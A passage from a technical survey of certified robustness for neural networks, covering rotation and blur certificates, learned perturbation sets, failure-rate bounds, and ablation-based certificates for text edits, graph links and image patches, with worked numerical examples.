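The TSS certificates for rotation also start from the clean image, so they are distributional in this sense. Blur is resolvable, but more blur can't undo it, so a certificate computed on a blurred photograph covers only further blurring and doesn't show that the sharp original would be classified the same way.

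With E computed for each test image, Fischer and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 90% on MNIST and 22% on CIFAR-10 for rotations within ±30°, on 1,000 images with 99% confidence. These are corrected figures, published after they fixed a bug in their code. They also report 16% on ImageNet, but for that dataset they replaced the bound on the error with the largest value over ten random angles, so the result holds only against an attacker who picks angles at random. The same limit applies to the claim in their introduction that half of the inputs on Restricted ImageNet, a ten-class version, are certifiably robust to rotations within ±30°.

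### Surrogates and varying rates

GSmooth (2022) addresses transformations that are hard to analyse, such as defocus blur and pixelation. It trains an image-to-image network, called a surrogate, to imitate the transformation at any setting. The surrogate processes the setting and the image separately, adds the results and passes the sum through further layers. GSmooth then adds noise in a higher-dimensional space that includes the setting, so that noise and attack combine by addition even when the transformation doesn't compose. The certified range depends on how quickly the surrogate's internal values change with the setting.

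Such a certificate applies to the surrogate's images, which differ from the real ones. GSmooth proves that if the surrogate stays within a small distance of the true transformation, the certified radius shrinks by an amount proportional to that distance. Measuring the error on sample images doesn't prove that the surrogate stays this close, because the sample may miss the worst setting or image. TSS's interpolation bound covers every angle in the range, so its rotation certificates don't have this problem.

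General Lipschitz, from 2023, handles resolvable transformations whose settings don't add when two are applied in a row. It bounds how fast the vote can change as the setting changes, then integrates this bound from the unaltered image to the attacker's setting. This resembles the differential method that Yang and colleagues use for additive noise, except that the rate can vary with the setting. Gamma correction, which raises each pixel value to a power g, is a simple example. Applying two corrections in a row multiplies their powers, so a small step dg has an effect proportional to dg/g, and the total effect of going from 1 to g is proportional to ln g. If the logarithm of the random power is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.3 and p_A = 0.99, the certificate holds for |ln g| below 0.7, or powers between about 0.5 and 2. When the integral has no formula, a program has to evaluate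 it numerically, and a strict proof must allow for the numerical error.

### Bounding the transformed pixels

White-box methods can also certify a range of settings. Semantify-NN, the method from *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations*, adds layers in front of the network that take the setting as input and apply the transformation, then propagates bounds through the extended network. For a rotation, the extra layers contain sines, cosines, products and the interpolation rule. Each one adds slack, and the bounds on the pixels can become too loose to certify anything.

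DeepG avoids this by treating the value of each transformed pixel as a single function of the angle. To find a straight line that stays below this function, it proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the pixel's value at a number of sampled angles, and find the line that lies on or below all these values with the smallest average gap.
2. Compute a limit on how fast the gap between the pixel value and the line can change with the angle.
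3. Divide the range into small pieces. In each piece, the gap can't be smaller than its value at the midpoint minus the limit times half the width of the piece. Lower the line if any of these values is negative.

For example, if the gap changes by at most 29 per radian and the program divides one degree into 250 pieces, the gap can fall by at most 0.001 between a midpoint and the edge of its piece. A second line bounds the pixel from above in the same way. All the lines depend on the same angle, so bound propagation accounts for the pixels rotating together.

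*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes Super-DeepG, a faster version of DeepG for graphics processors. DeepG runs an optimisation solver for every pixel and refines its pieces one at a time. Because the best line must touch at least one of the sampled values, Super-DeepG reduces the first step to a formula that tries each value in turn. It also makes all pieces equally wide so that it can check them together.

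The next table compares the two tools on small convolutional networks, with 100 test images per row. The certificates have no failure probability. The networks differ between rows, so the table also includes their ordinary accuracy.

| Data and transformation | Accuracy | Certified by DeepG | Certified by Super-DeepG | Seconds per image, DeepG | Seconds per image, Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
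| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 98% | 98% | 98% | 210.7 | 0.40 |
| MNIST, shift ±1 pixel | 99% | 98% | 98% | 460.9 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 74% | 65% | 65% | 2,389.7 | 7.58 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1% | 79% | 69% | 75% | 248.1 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, shearing ±2% | 72% | 69% | 69% | 278.3 | 0.71 |

With only ten sampled angles, the CIFAR-10 rotation time dropped to 1.90 seconds and the tool still certified 65%. The largest speed-up in the table is 526-fold, partly because DeepG ran on a 20-core processor and Super-DeepG on a graphics card.

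Another tool, FGV, also runs on graphics cards. It bounds each pixel's value with an interval, which is faster but looser, and compensates by splitting the range of angles into very small steps. On a CIFAR-10 network trained specifically for FGV, the two tools certified almost the same share of images, about 63%, in about a second per image. On the CIFAR-10 rotation network in the table, FGV certified at most 23% of images. Reducing the steps to two millionths of a degree raised its time to 443 seconds per image but didn't certify any more images.

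Super-DeepG also worked on a TinyImageNet network that had not been trained for geometric changes. The network's accuracy was 59%, and Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations within ±5°, taking 3.73 seconds per image. FGV certified at most 10% before it ran out of memory.

The closest comparison between the white-box and smoothing methods is on CIFAR-10 at ±10°, where TSS certified 70.6% and Super-DeepG 65%. These figures don't show which method is better, because the networks differ and the standard error with 100 images is about five points. Smoothing has done better over wider ranges. At ±30°, Li and colleagues report 63.6% for TSS and 10.6% for the original DeepG. They limited the baselines to 1,000 seconds per image, so a faster implementation might narrow the gap.

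### Several transformations at once

An attacker can rotate a picture and brighten it too, which separate certificates for the two changes don't cover. For settings that add up, a joint certificate is simple. If the noise on setting i is Gaussian with standard deviation σ_i, the condition is

√( Σ (a_i/σ_i)² ) < Φ⁻¹(p_A).

A vote share of 93.3% is enough to rule out a successful attack that changes one setting by 1.5 standard deviations. If two settings can each change by that much, the required share is 98.3%. The number of noisy copies doesn't have to grow with the number of settings, but the base classifier must handle more kinds of noise at once.

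Rotation can be combined with brightness by adding brightness noise with standard deviation σ_b to the pixel noise. For shifts of up to b, the l2 radius at each sampled angle must then exceed

√( M² + (σb/σ_b)² ).

If the attacker can also make an arbitrary pixel change of l2 size r, M + r replaces M. This covers an attacker who rotates the image imprecisely or adds faint noise afterwards. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at ±30° fell from 63.6% for rotation alone to 61.4% with brightness shifts of up to 0.2, and to 55.2% with an extra l2 change of 0.05. On ImageNet, the figures were 30.4%, 26.8% and 26.6%.

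The amount of computation grows much faster when several settings involve interpolation. A grid of 556 angles and 556 zoom factors has about 309,000 points, and TSS would have to run smoothing at each of them. The error correction in Super-DeepG grows in the same way, because N pieces per setting become N^d cells for d settings. With N = 250, that is 62,500 cells for two settings and about 15.6 million for three. The network also has to be verified more often. For shifts of up to one pixel in each direction, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues cut both axes into steps of 0.2, which makes 100 verification problems per image.

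Li and colleagues mostly test one or two transformations at a time, partly because stronger combinations produce pictures that even people find hard to recognise. This happens when every setting is near its limit, but an attacker could combine small amounts of rotation, zoom and shear and keep the picture easy to recognise. These methods can't practically certify all three together, because a fine enough grid would take too much computation.

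## What can be proved when the change has no exact formula?

No short formula turns a photograph of a street into one of the same street in fog, or a photograph of a face into one of the same face ten years older. But a neural network can learn to imitate such changes from examples, and a certificate can then cover everything the network produces. Another option is a weaker guarantee that only limits how often a random change causes an error.

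### Learning the perturbation set

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start from pairs of images in which one is an altered version of the other. They train a generator g that takes the original image x and a list of numbers z, called a code, and returns an altered version of x. The learned perturbation set contains the outputs for every code up to a chosen length:

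S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ r }.

The codes form an ordinary l2 ball, so methods for l2 balls can work on the codes instead of the pixels.

The generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, an encoder summarises the difference between the two images in a pair as a code, and the generator learns to rebuild the altered image from x and that code. A penalty keeps the codes close to a normal distribution, so most changes in the training data get fairly short codes.

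Wong and Kolter want the set to have two properties. First, it should contain real changes, meaning that some code in the ball produces nearly the same picture as a real altered image. They measure this by finding the code whose output is closest to a held-out altered image and recording the remaining error. Second, real changes should have a high probability under randomly drawn codes, which they measure by the average error between the altered image and the outputs of random codes. They prove that a low enough training loss implies both properties, but the proof doesn't cover kinds of change that are missing from the data. The average error can also be low even if a few codes produce absurd pictures, or pictures whose correct label has changed.

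The method was tested on CIFAR-10 with twelve computer-generated corruptions at the highest severity, including fog, snow, frost, several blurs and JPEG compression. The average error between the corrupted image and the closest output was 0.005. If this is a mean squared error on pixel values between 0 and 1, a typical value is off by about 0.07, or 18 steps out of 255, and the Euclidean distance between the two images is about 3.9.

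Certification used 10,000 samples per image, with Gaussian noise added to the codes. The three radii in the table are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of code length for the corruptions.

| Noise on the code | Accuracy on corrupted images | Certified at 2.7 | Certified at 3.9 | Certified at 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.84 | 92.5% | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1.22 | 92.6% | 66.1% | 15.3% | 0% |
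| σ = 3.19 | 84.7% | 86.7% | 39.4% | 0% |

The 86.7% looks doubtful because it equals that network's accuracy on clean images. If it were correct, every correctly classified image would still be certified at radius 2.7, yet more than half of them would have lost their certificates by radius 3.9.

Mild corruptions have codes with small norms. A ball of radius 5 contains all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but leaves out fog, frost and snow. The certificates at radius 3.9 therefore cover mainly blur and compression, and hardly any weather corruptions.

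The proof also assumes that the system votes over g(z + noise, x), where x is the original image and z is the attacker's code, so the guarantee holds for a system that has both. A deployed system usually receives only the altered image. It could run that image through the generator again, but the result need not match any output for the original, just as rotating an image twice with interpolation doesn't give the same result as rotating it once by the combined angle.

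Wong and Kolter also learned real lighting changes from about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label every pixel with its material. Against the worst codes an attack could find, a model trained on the photographs reached 27.1% accuracy and one trained on worst-case codes reached 35.4%. Both figures come from attacks, so they are only upper bounds on worst-case accuracy.

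### Following a line through the generator

A white-box verifier can treat the generator and the classifier as one network that takes a code and returns class scores. This is easiest when the codes lie on a straight line. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, encode a photograph of a face and its mirror image, then decode the points on the line between the two codes. The pictures show the head turning from one side to the other. Their method, ApproxLine, checks whether a classifier's answer to a question such as "is this person bald?" stays the same along the whole line.

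Ordinary bound propagation fails here because it encloses all the pictures in a convex set. That set includes the pixel-by-pixel average of the first and last pictures, which shows two overlaid faces and which the generator never produces.

ApproxLine follows the line through the network. A layer of weights turns a straight segment into another straight segment, and a ReLU bends it only where a value crosses zero, so the line becomes a chain of segments. Following every segment gives an exact answer, but the number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of layers. ApproxLine therefore replaces runs of short neighbouring segments with boxes and uses interval arithmetic to pass them through the later layers.

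In one worked example, the decoder turns the line into four segments that make up 20%, 20%, 20% and 40% of its length. A ReLU splits two of them, making six. ApproxLine covers the first five, which make up 60% of the line, with a single box. The classifier assigns the right class to every point in the box but not to part of the last segment, so it is right on at least 60% of the line. This bound involves no sampling and has no failure probability.

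A line between two codes may also include unintended changes. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, point out that a line between two views of a face may change the person's gender. Their method, GCert, looks for directions in the space of codes that each change one property, such as the weather or whether the eyes are open. It calculates how the generator's output responds to small changes in the code and splits this response into perpendicular directions. It also retrains the generator so that pictures change gradually along each direction. An exact verifier can then follow a segment in one direction, and for a fixed number of layers, the computation required grows only polynomially with the network's width.

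Yuan and colleagues describe this certification as sound and complete, which is true for the generator's pictures. If G is the generator and F the classifier, the proof establishes that F(G(z)) is the same for every code z on the segment, but not that the segment matches real rain or ageing. Perpendicular codes need not correspond to independent properties, and GCert defines gradual change using a measure of similarity in meaning that has no formula. Yuan and colleagues also state that GCert can't certify changes that were absent from the generator's training data.

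*Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) describes a method in which the classifier and the generator share an encoder. The verifier checks the rest of the classifier for every code in a ball in the encoder's output space, so the proof doesn't involve the generator. The generator can turn codes from the ball into images for a person to inspect, but the proof covers an altered photograph only if the encoder maps it to a code inside the ball.

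*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) applies Gaussian smoothing to codes to compare a standard bird classifier with a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts readable attributes and then derives the species from them. The standard classifier generally had the larger certified radii. A radius measured in codes is meaningful only for its own generator, so it can't be compared with radii from other work.

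ApproxLine and GCert rely on generators that produce an image in one pass. Diffusion models make better images, but they run a large network many times per image, and a line sent through every pass would break into far more segments.

### Changes described in words

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no generator and no examples of the change. The method works with CLIP, a model that maps pictures and captions to vectors of length 1 in the same space. CLIP classifies a picture by choosing the class whose caption vector has the largest dot product with the picture's vector.

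The user describes the change with two captions, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". The method takes the part of the picture's vector that lies in the plane of the two caption vectors, rotates it towards the second caption and leaves the rest unchanged. At angle φ, the margin between two classes is

A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

where A, B and C are known numbers. Solving for zero gives every point at which the class can change. For one picture of a gyoza, the answer stayed the same for 77% of the path towards "triangular" and then became "samosa".

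This result is exact for the path, but the vectors of real photographs of triangular gyoza may not lie on it. If the method allows for an error of up to b, the margin must exceed b‖u − v‖, where u and v are the caption vectors of the two classes. The margin is the dot product of a unit vector with u − v, so it can't exceed ‖u − v‖, and nothing can be certified once b reaches 1. The formal assumption is that b is at least the distance between the vectors of a picture and a matching caption. In CLIP, their dot product is typically around 0.3, which corresponds to a distance of about 1.2. The distance between the path and real altered pictures may be much smaller, but the researchers don't measure it and try different values of b instead.

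They compared the share of the path on which the class stays the same with the same share on a path fitted to actual pictures. For generated picture sequences, the average difference was at most 9.6 percentage points when captions defined the change. For real photographs, it reached 26.8 points, on aircraft seen from different viewpoints. CLIP itself ordered the real photographs, so even this test isn't fully independent of the model.

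### How close are the generated changes to real ones?

A certificate for generated images extends to a real altered image if the classifier is also robust to the difference between that image and the nearest generated one. TSS used this argument for rotations between its sampled angles, and could prove a limit on the difference for every angle. For the learned CIFAR-10 corruptions, the difference has an average length of about 3.9 over test images, but standard Gaussian smoothing certifies only 4% of CIFAR-10 images even at the smaller radius of 2.25. No one has a limit on the difference that holds for every possible fog.

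An ordinary network was 67.0% accurate on the twelve corruptions used to train the generator and 68.1% accurate on three that the generator never saw (Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation), so the two groups were about equally hard. With σ = 0.84 on the codes, accuracy rose to 92.5% and 84.2%, so much of the improvement carried over to the unseen corruptions. With σ = 3.19, accuracy was 84.7% and 65.0%, so none of the improvement carried over. A generator certificate is therefore a guarantee about the generated images but only encouraging evidence about similar real changes.

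### Bounding the rate of failure

If a tester can draw changes at random, a bound on the failure rate needs no geometry at all. Suppose the tester draws 10,000 altered images independently from a stated distribution and the classifier gets every one right. With a true failure rate of p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^10,000. Setting that probability to 0.001 gives

p = 1 − 0.001^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.00069.

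The tester can therefore state with 99.9% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.07%. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound again, applied to failures instead of votes. It holds for any classifier and any change that someone can sample, but lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 6.9 million draws without a failure.

An attacker can choose the change instead of drawing it at random. Suppose the changes are rotations of up to 30° in either direction, and the classifier fails only between 17.000° and 17.003°. The failure rate over random angles is 0.005%, and there is a 61% chance that 10,000 random angles all miss this interval. An attacker who finds it can use 17.001° and succeed every time.

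In high dimensions, a misclassified input can be very close to the original even if random noise rarely causes an error. If a classifier has a flat boundary at distance 4σ from a CIFAR-10 image, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per coordinate crosses it about three times in 100,000. The noise is about 55σ long, while an attacker needs a change about a fourteenth of that length.

A bound on the failure rate across possible changes can be correct even when adversarial examples exist. The small failure probability in randomized smoothing, by contrast, comes from the sampling used to compute the certificate and doesn't depend on which change the attacker chooses.

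### Small rates from few samples

Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, try to prove much lower failure rates with fewer samples by using the class probabilities as well as the final answers. Let Z be the largest change in any class probability under a random transformation, and let d be half the gap between the two highest probabilities for the original image. The class can't change unless Z is at least d. For every t > 0,

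P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[exp(tZ)] / exp(td),

where E is the average over random transformations. The program estimates this average from 200 samples and chooses the t that gives the smallest bound. It repeats this 30 times, takes the largest of the 30 bounds and divides it by 0.9 as a safety margin.

On CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10°, the method certified 64.6% of images at a failure rate below one in ten billion. The same network classified 73.4% of images correctly at every angle on a test grid. Unlike smoothing, the method certifies the original classifier, which still needs only one run per prediction.

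No method can establish such a rate from 6,000 samples without a strong assumption, which here is that the standard deviation of exp(tZ) is about the same size as its mean. Suppose one transformation in 100,000 flips the class with certainty and the rest leave the probabilities almost unchanged. For large t, the standard deviation is then more than 300 times the mean. There is a 94% chance that all 6,000 samples miss these transformations, and the program then reports a failure rate of practically zero.

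Two of the published results also look inconsistent. For combined scaling and brightness changes, CC-Cert certified 10.4% of CIFAR-10 images and 13.4% of MNIST images at the one-in-ten-billion level, but only 10.2% and 13.0% passed a test on a coarse grid of settings. The difference is one or two images out of 500. Unless the two tests used different images, at least one certified image failed the grid test, which would be very unlikely if the bound were right. Pautov and colleagues leave worst-case changes to future work.

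*PROVEN* (2018) uses the network's structure to reach low failure rates. It combines the linear bounds of white-box verification with limits on how far a sum of independent random changes can stray from its average. Suppose the margin is an equally weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, and each value changes by at most r. In the worst case, all the values change in the same direction and the margin falls by 3,072r. If the changes are independent and zero on average, the probability that the margin falls by more than about 238r is at most 0.01%. The certified r can therefore be about 13 times as large, but the guarantee no longer covers coordinated changes.

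### Random prompts and random answers

For language models, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, study random changes to a prompt that leave its meaning alone, such as typos, invisible characters and new formatting. They bound how far such changes can move the score of an answer. If the average shift is at most C and the variance at most V, the score moves by less than

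C + √(V·m/φ)

on all m prompts at once, with probability at least 1 − φ. For one prompt and φ = 1%, this is C plus ten standard deviations. For 100 prompts, it is C plus a hundred. The formula holds for any distribution of changes, but it needs true upper limits on C and V, and samples supply only estimates. The experiments use three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and 200 examples per task with 200 random variants of each. Zhou and colleagues also subtract an estimate of the average shift from the score, which reduces C without retraining the whole model.

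Other work bounds the rate of bad responses. *Lumos* (2025) draws independent prompts from a stated distribution and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of acceptable responses. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that if a sample contains no harmful response, the lower bound on the probability of harm is zero, so the sample can't distinguish a safe model from one that is rarely harmful.

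*BEAVER* (2025) uses the probabilities that the model assigns to complete responses instead of sampling. The total probability of the responses known to satisfy a rule is a lower bound on the probability that the model follows the rule. Subtracting the total probability of the responses known to break it from one gives an upper bound. This method can account for rare responses that a sample would miss, but each calculation covers only one prompt.

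### When the whole distribution moves

Some changes affect a whole stream of inputs, as when winter photographs replace summer ones. A guarantee of accuracy over that stream needs a measure of how far the distribution has moved.

The f-divergence method from smoothing works here too, with the distribution of inputs in place of the noise. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate and the new distribution has a KL divergence of at most 0.02 from the old one. Its accuracy q on the new distribution must satisfy

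q ln(q/0.9) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.1) ≤ 0.02,

so q is at least about 83.5%. This suits changes in the mix of inputs, such as more trucks and fewer cars. If the new photographs all contain snow and the old ones never did, the divergence is infinite and the bound is useless.

Wasserstein distance (also called transport distance) can measure a change that has no exact formula. It is the smallest average distance that inputs have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. An image with certified radius r keeps its predicted class until it has moved at least r, so the worst-case shift moves the images with the smallest radii first.

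Suppose that a classifier gets 40 out of 100 images wrong, and that the other 60 are certified in groups of 20 at radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If the images move by 0.1 on average, they move by 10 in total. Flipping the 20 images certified at 0.25 takes at least 5 of that total, and the remaining 5 can flip at most ten of the images certified at 0.5. Accuracy is therefore at least 30%, provided that the correct labels don't change. Unlike a sampling bound, this holds even if an attacker chooses which images to move and in what direction. For shifts of this kind, Wong and Kolter cite a 2017 method by Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi that bounds the average loss instead of the accuracy.

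Fog moves most photographs much further in pixel distance than any certified radius, so a useful bound for weather would have to measure distance in a generator's codes. Such a bound would cover only weather that the generator can produce. It would also require stating in advance how far the distribution will move, and records of past winters provide only an estimate for the next one.

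## How are text edits, patches and mixed inputs certified?

Additive noise does not suit discrete inputs such as words, which have no intermediate values, or graph links, which are either present or absent. It can be added to pixels, but it protects poorly against an attacker who changes a few of them completely. Turning eight black pixels of a greyscale digit white is a change of Euclidean length √8, or about 2.8. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, Gaussian smoothing certifies a radius of at most 1.91, which covers only three such pixels.

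For these inputs, the defender randomly removes or replaces whole parts instead. If the attacker has changed only a few parts, often none of them remain, and the classifier then receives exactly what it would have received without the attack.

### Keeping a few pixels at random

In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) keep k of an image's d pixels, chosen uniformly at random, and erase the rest. The smoothed classifier takes a vote over many such selections.

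Suppose an attacker changes r pixels. Only selections that contain at least one of them can produce a different answer. The chance of such a selection is

Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In the worst case, all of these selections switch from class A to another class, so A's vote share falls by Δ. The certificate therefore holds if

p_A − Δ > 1/2.

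An MNIST digit has d = 784 pixels. If the selection keeps k = 45 of them and r = 8 pixels have been changed, the chance that it misses all eight is (739/784) × (738/783) × … × (732/777), or about 0.62. Δ is then about 0.38, so p_A must exceed about 0.88. At r = 12, Δ exceeds one half, so even a unanimous vote can certify robustness to at most 11 changed pixels. Keeping only five pixels would raise that maximum to 101, but the smoothed classifier's accuracy would drop from about 97% to 32%.

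The network also has to distinguish an erased pixel from a black one. Levine and Feizi therefore encode a grey value s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and an erased pixel as (0, 0).

With k = 45, they certified more than half of the MNIST test images against any change to eight pixels. On ImageNet, the median was 16 pixels, counting a pixel once no matter how many of its three colour values change. They compare this with the method of Lee and colleagues, which replaces pixels with random values and reached medians of four pixels on MNIST and one on ImageNet. A likely reason for the difference is that a network can ignore an erased pixel but can't distinguish a random value from a real one.

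### Ordering outcomes by likelihood ratio

Subtracting Δ gives a tight bound when the noise erases pixels, because every outcome either becomes impossible after the attack or keeps its old probability, as with uniform noise in a cube. With random replacement, most outcomes remain possible after the attack, but their probabilities change. Lee and colleagues get a tight certificate for this case by grouping outcomes by likelihood ratio, the probability before the attack divided by the probability after it.

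Suppose each entry of the input is 0 or 1, and the noise keeps an entry with probability 0.8 and flips it otherwise. An attacker changes two entries. The other entries have the same noise distribution before and after the attack, so they cancel in the likelihood ratio. This leaves three groups of noisy inputs, which match the original input in zero, one or two of the changed entries.

| What the noisy copy shows in the two entries | Probability before the attack | Probability after | Ratio |
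|---|---|---|---|
| Both original values | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 |
| One original, one altered | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Both altered values | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1/16 |

Let h_i be the share of group i on which the classifier answers A. The worst classifier minimises the sum of h_i times the group's probability after the attack. Each h_i must lie between 0 and 1, and the same sum with the probabilities before the attack must equal p_A. This is a small linear program, and filling the groups in descending order of the ratio of their probability before the attack to that after it solves it exactly.

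With p_A = 0.97, the worst-case classifier answers A on the first two groups, which have a combined probability of 0.96 before the attack, and on a quarter of the last group. After the attack, A has 0.04 + 0.32 + 0.16, or 52% of the votes, so the certificate holds. Subtracting the largest possible drop in a class's probability, 0.60, would have failed to certify even a unanimous vote, because it would leave only 0.40.

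### Links in a graph

Graph neural networks classify items partly by their links, such as the citations between papers. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) point out in *EvA* that adding or removing a few links can lower such a network's accuracy below that of a model that ignores links.

Most real graphs are sparse, so flipping every possible link with the same probability would ruin them. In a graph with 2,000 nodes and 5,000 links, for example, flipping 1% of the roughly two million possible links adds about 20,000 false ones. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) therefore uses one probability for deleting links and another for adding them. The certificate comes from the same linear program, and the number of groups depends on how many links the attacker changes, not on the size of the graph.

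Suppose the noise deletes 80% of the real links and adds 0.01% of the missing ones. The noisy graph then has about 1,000 real links and 200 false ones. For a vote share of 99%, the linear program certifies up to 17 deleted links but only three added ones. If the attacker deletes a link, it makes little difference because the noise would probably have deleted it anyway. An added link is harmless only when the noise deletes it, and the chance that the noise deletes all three is 0.8³, or 51%.

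### Insertions, deletions and substitutions in text

Randomly masking words works if the attacker can only substitute them. But inserting one word shifts every later word, so a position-by-position comparison would count all of them as changed. The natural measure for text is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another.

*RS-Del* (2023) certifies robustness within an edit distance by deleting each element of a sequence with probability q and closing the gaps. The usual proof would compare the probability of every shortened text before and after the attack. *RS-Del* describes this comparison as seemingly "insurmountable" because the set of texts within a given edit distance has an awkward shape. Its proof instead uses what the original and attacked texts have in common.

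Suppose the attacker substitutes r words. With probability q^r, the noise deletes all r of the original words, and it deletes all r substitutes from the altered text with the same probability. What survives then comes from the shared words and has the same distribution in both cases. A's vote share can therefore fall by at most 1 − q^r, which gives the condition

p_A − (1 − q^r) > 1/2.

When this holds, the guarantee also covers any other mix of r edits, so deletion noise protects against all three kinds of edit. With a vote share of 99%, a deletion rate of q = 0.9 certifies 6 edits and q = 0.99 certifies 66. Such high rates suit long inputs. Removing 90% of a 20-word sentence leaves about two words, while removing 99% of a million-byte program file leaves about 10,000 bytes.

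Since edit distance is the same in both directions, a certificate computed on an altered text also covers the original.

### Patches

An attacker who puts a sticker on an object controls a block of neighbouring pixels. An ablation certificate for 25 pixels covers a 5 by 5 patch, but also every other set of 25 pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has about 10⁵⁰ such sets, while the patch has only 784 possible positions. The certificate is weak because it covers so many sets that the patch could never occupy. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) reports that plain ablation certified at most 13.3% of CIFAR-10 images and 7.6% of MNIST images against 25 changed pixels.

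Keeping a band of neighbouring columns works much better against patches than keeping scattered pixels. If the band is four columns wide and can wrap around the edge, a CIFAR-10 image has 32 possible bands. A patch five columns wide overlaps 4 + 5 − 1 = 8 of them, or 25%. The same number of pixels chosen at random would include part of the patch about 97% of the time.

With only 32 bands, the program can classify all of them and count the votes exactly, so the certificate has no sampling error. The attacker can change at most eight votes, and each change can move one vote from the winner to a rival, cutting the lead by up to two. A lead of more than 16 votes, such as 25 to 7, is therefore safe.

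Another approach, double masking, hides a small part of the picture and keeps the rest. The designer chooses a set of masks so that, wherever an allowed patch appears, at least one mask covers it completely. The system classifies the picture under each mask and returns the answer if all the predictions agree. If they disagree, it takes each masked picture that gave a minority answer and adds every other mask in turn. If one of these pictures keeps its answer under every added mask, the system returns that answer. Otherwise, it returns the majority answer.

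The certificate requires the classifier to be right on the clean image under each mask alone and under each pair of masks. A wrong minority answer can't stay the same under every added mask, because one of those masks hides the patch. When the first mask hides the patch, the classifier always gives the right answer, so that answer is either already in the majority or stays the same under every added mask. With 36 masks, the check takes 666 runs of the classifier.

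### Few changed pixels and an ordinary network

The methods so far certify a vote or a masking procedure. To certify a single network against changes to a few pixels, a verifier has to bound the network's output over an l0 ball, which isn't convex. With three inputs, of which two may change, the ball consists of three intersecting planes. Linear bound propagation gives the same bounds for this set as for its convex hull, because a linear function has the same minimum on both.

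Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) describe this hull exactly in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*. They express each entry's change as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction. If the attacker can change up to t entries, the hull is the set of points in the input box whose fractions add up to at most t.

The minimum of a linear function over the hull is easy to compute. The program calculates how much each entry alone could lower the function, then subtracts the t largest reductions from the function's original value. In the paper's example, the function is 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃, the inputs are −0.3, 0 and 0.65, and each can move anywhere between −1 and 1. The function starts at 3.95, and the three entries can lower it by 1.4, 3 and 11.55. If two may change, the minimum is 3.95 − 3 − 11.55, or −10.6, while a bound over the whole box gives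 −12. In the paper's small example network, using the hull instead of the box raises the lower bound on the output from −1 to 0.05, which is enough for a proof.

Dropping the box and keeping only the limit on the fractions adds almost no volume when there are many inputs, but it makes the bound much worse (−19.15 in the example) because one entry can then use the whole allowance and leave the permitted range. As with UCAN's ellipsoids, volume is a poor guide to what a method can guarantee.

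Even the exact hull is rarely enough by itself. For a single changed pixel, it verified 94 of the 97 robust images on one MNIST network, but none on the largest MNIST network or on the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. It is more useful inside CoVerD, an exact verifier that covers all choices of t pixels with overlapping sets of up to 200 pixels, checks each set, and splits those that fail. The hull's tighter bounds let CoVerD verify larger sets, which made it 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks. Some images still took hours on eight GPUs.

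### Text and image changed together

Delattre and colleagues certify inputs against an attacker who changes some words and makes a small l2 change to a picture. They replace words at random and add Gaussian noise to the picture. Since the two kinds of noise are independent, the likelihood ratio of a joint outcome is the ratio for the text multiplied by the ratio for the picture.

A small example shows why two separate certificates don't combine. Suppose the text is one token with two possible values, the noise keeps the original token with probability 0.8, and p_A = 0.9. If only the token changes, A still gets at least 60% of the votes, so the prediction stays the same. If only the picture changes, the certified radius is 1.28σ.

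The worst classifier for a joint attack answers A whenever the token shows its original value. When the token shows the other value, it answers A only on the half of the noisy pictures that lie away from the direction of the attack. Before the attack, A's share of the votes is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, as required. If the attacker changes the token and also moves the picture by 0.32σ, the original token value appears in only 20% of the copies. In the other 80%, A's share falls from 50% to 37.5%. A's total is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5, or half the votes. The safe radius for the picture is therefore a quarter of what it is when only the picture is attacked.

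In general, the worst classifier answers A on every joint outcome whose probability the attack raises by less than some factor t. For each possible noisy text, the pictures that satisfy this form a half-space, as in the Gaussian proof, so the calculation is again one-dimensional. Summing the probabilities of these half-spaces over all noisy texts gives A's vote share as a function of t. With text alone, this function rises in jumps, so the worst classifier may have to answer A on only part of a group of outcomes with the same probability ratio. The Gaussian noise removes the jumps, so exactly one t matches p_A. The program finds this t by binary search, then computes A's share after the attack. It does this for the worst allowed text change, which depends only on the number of changed tokens when the noise treats all tokens alike.

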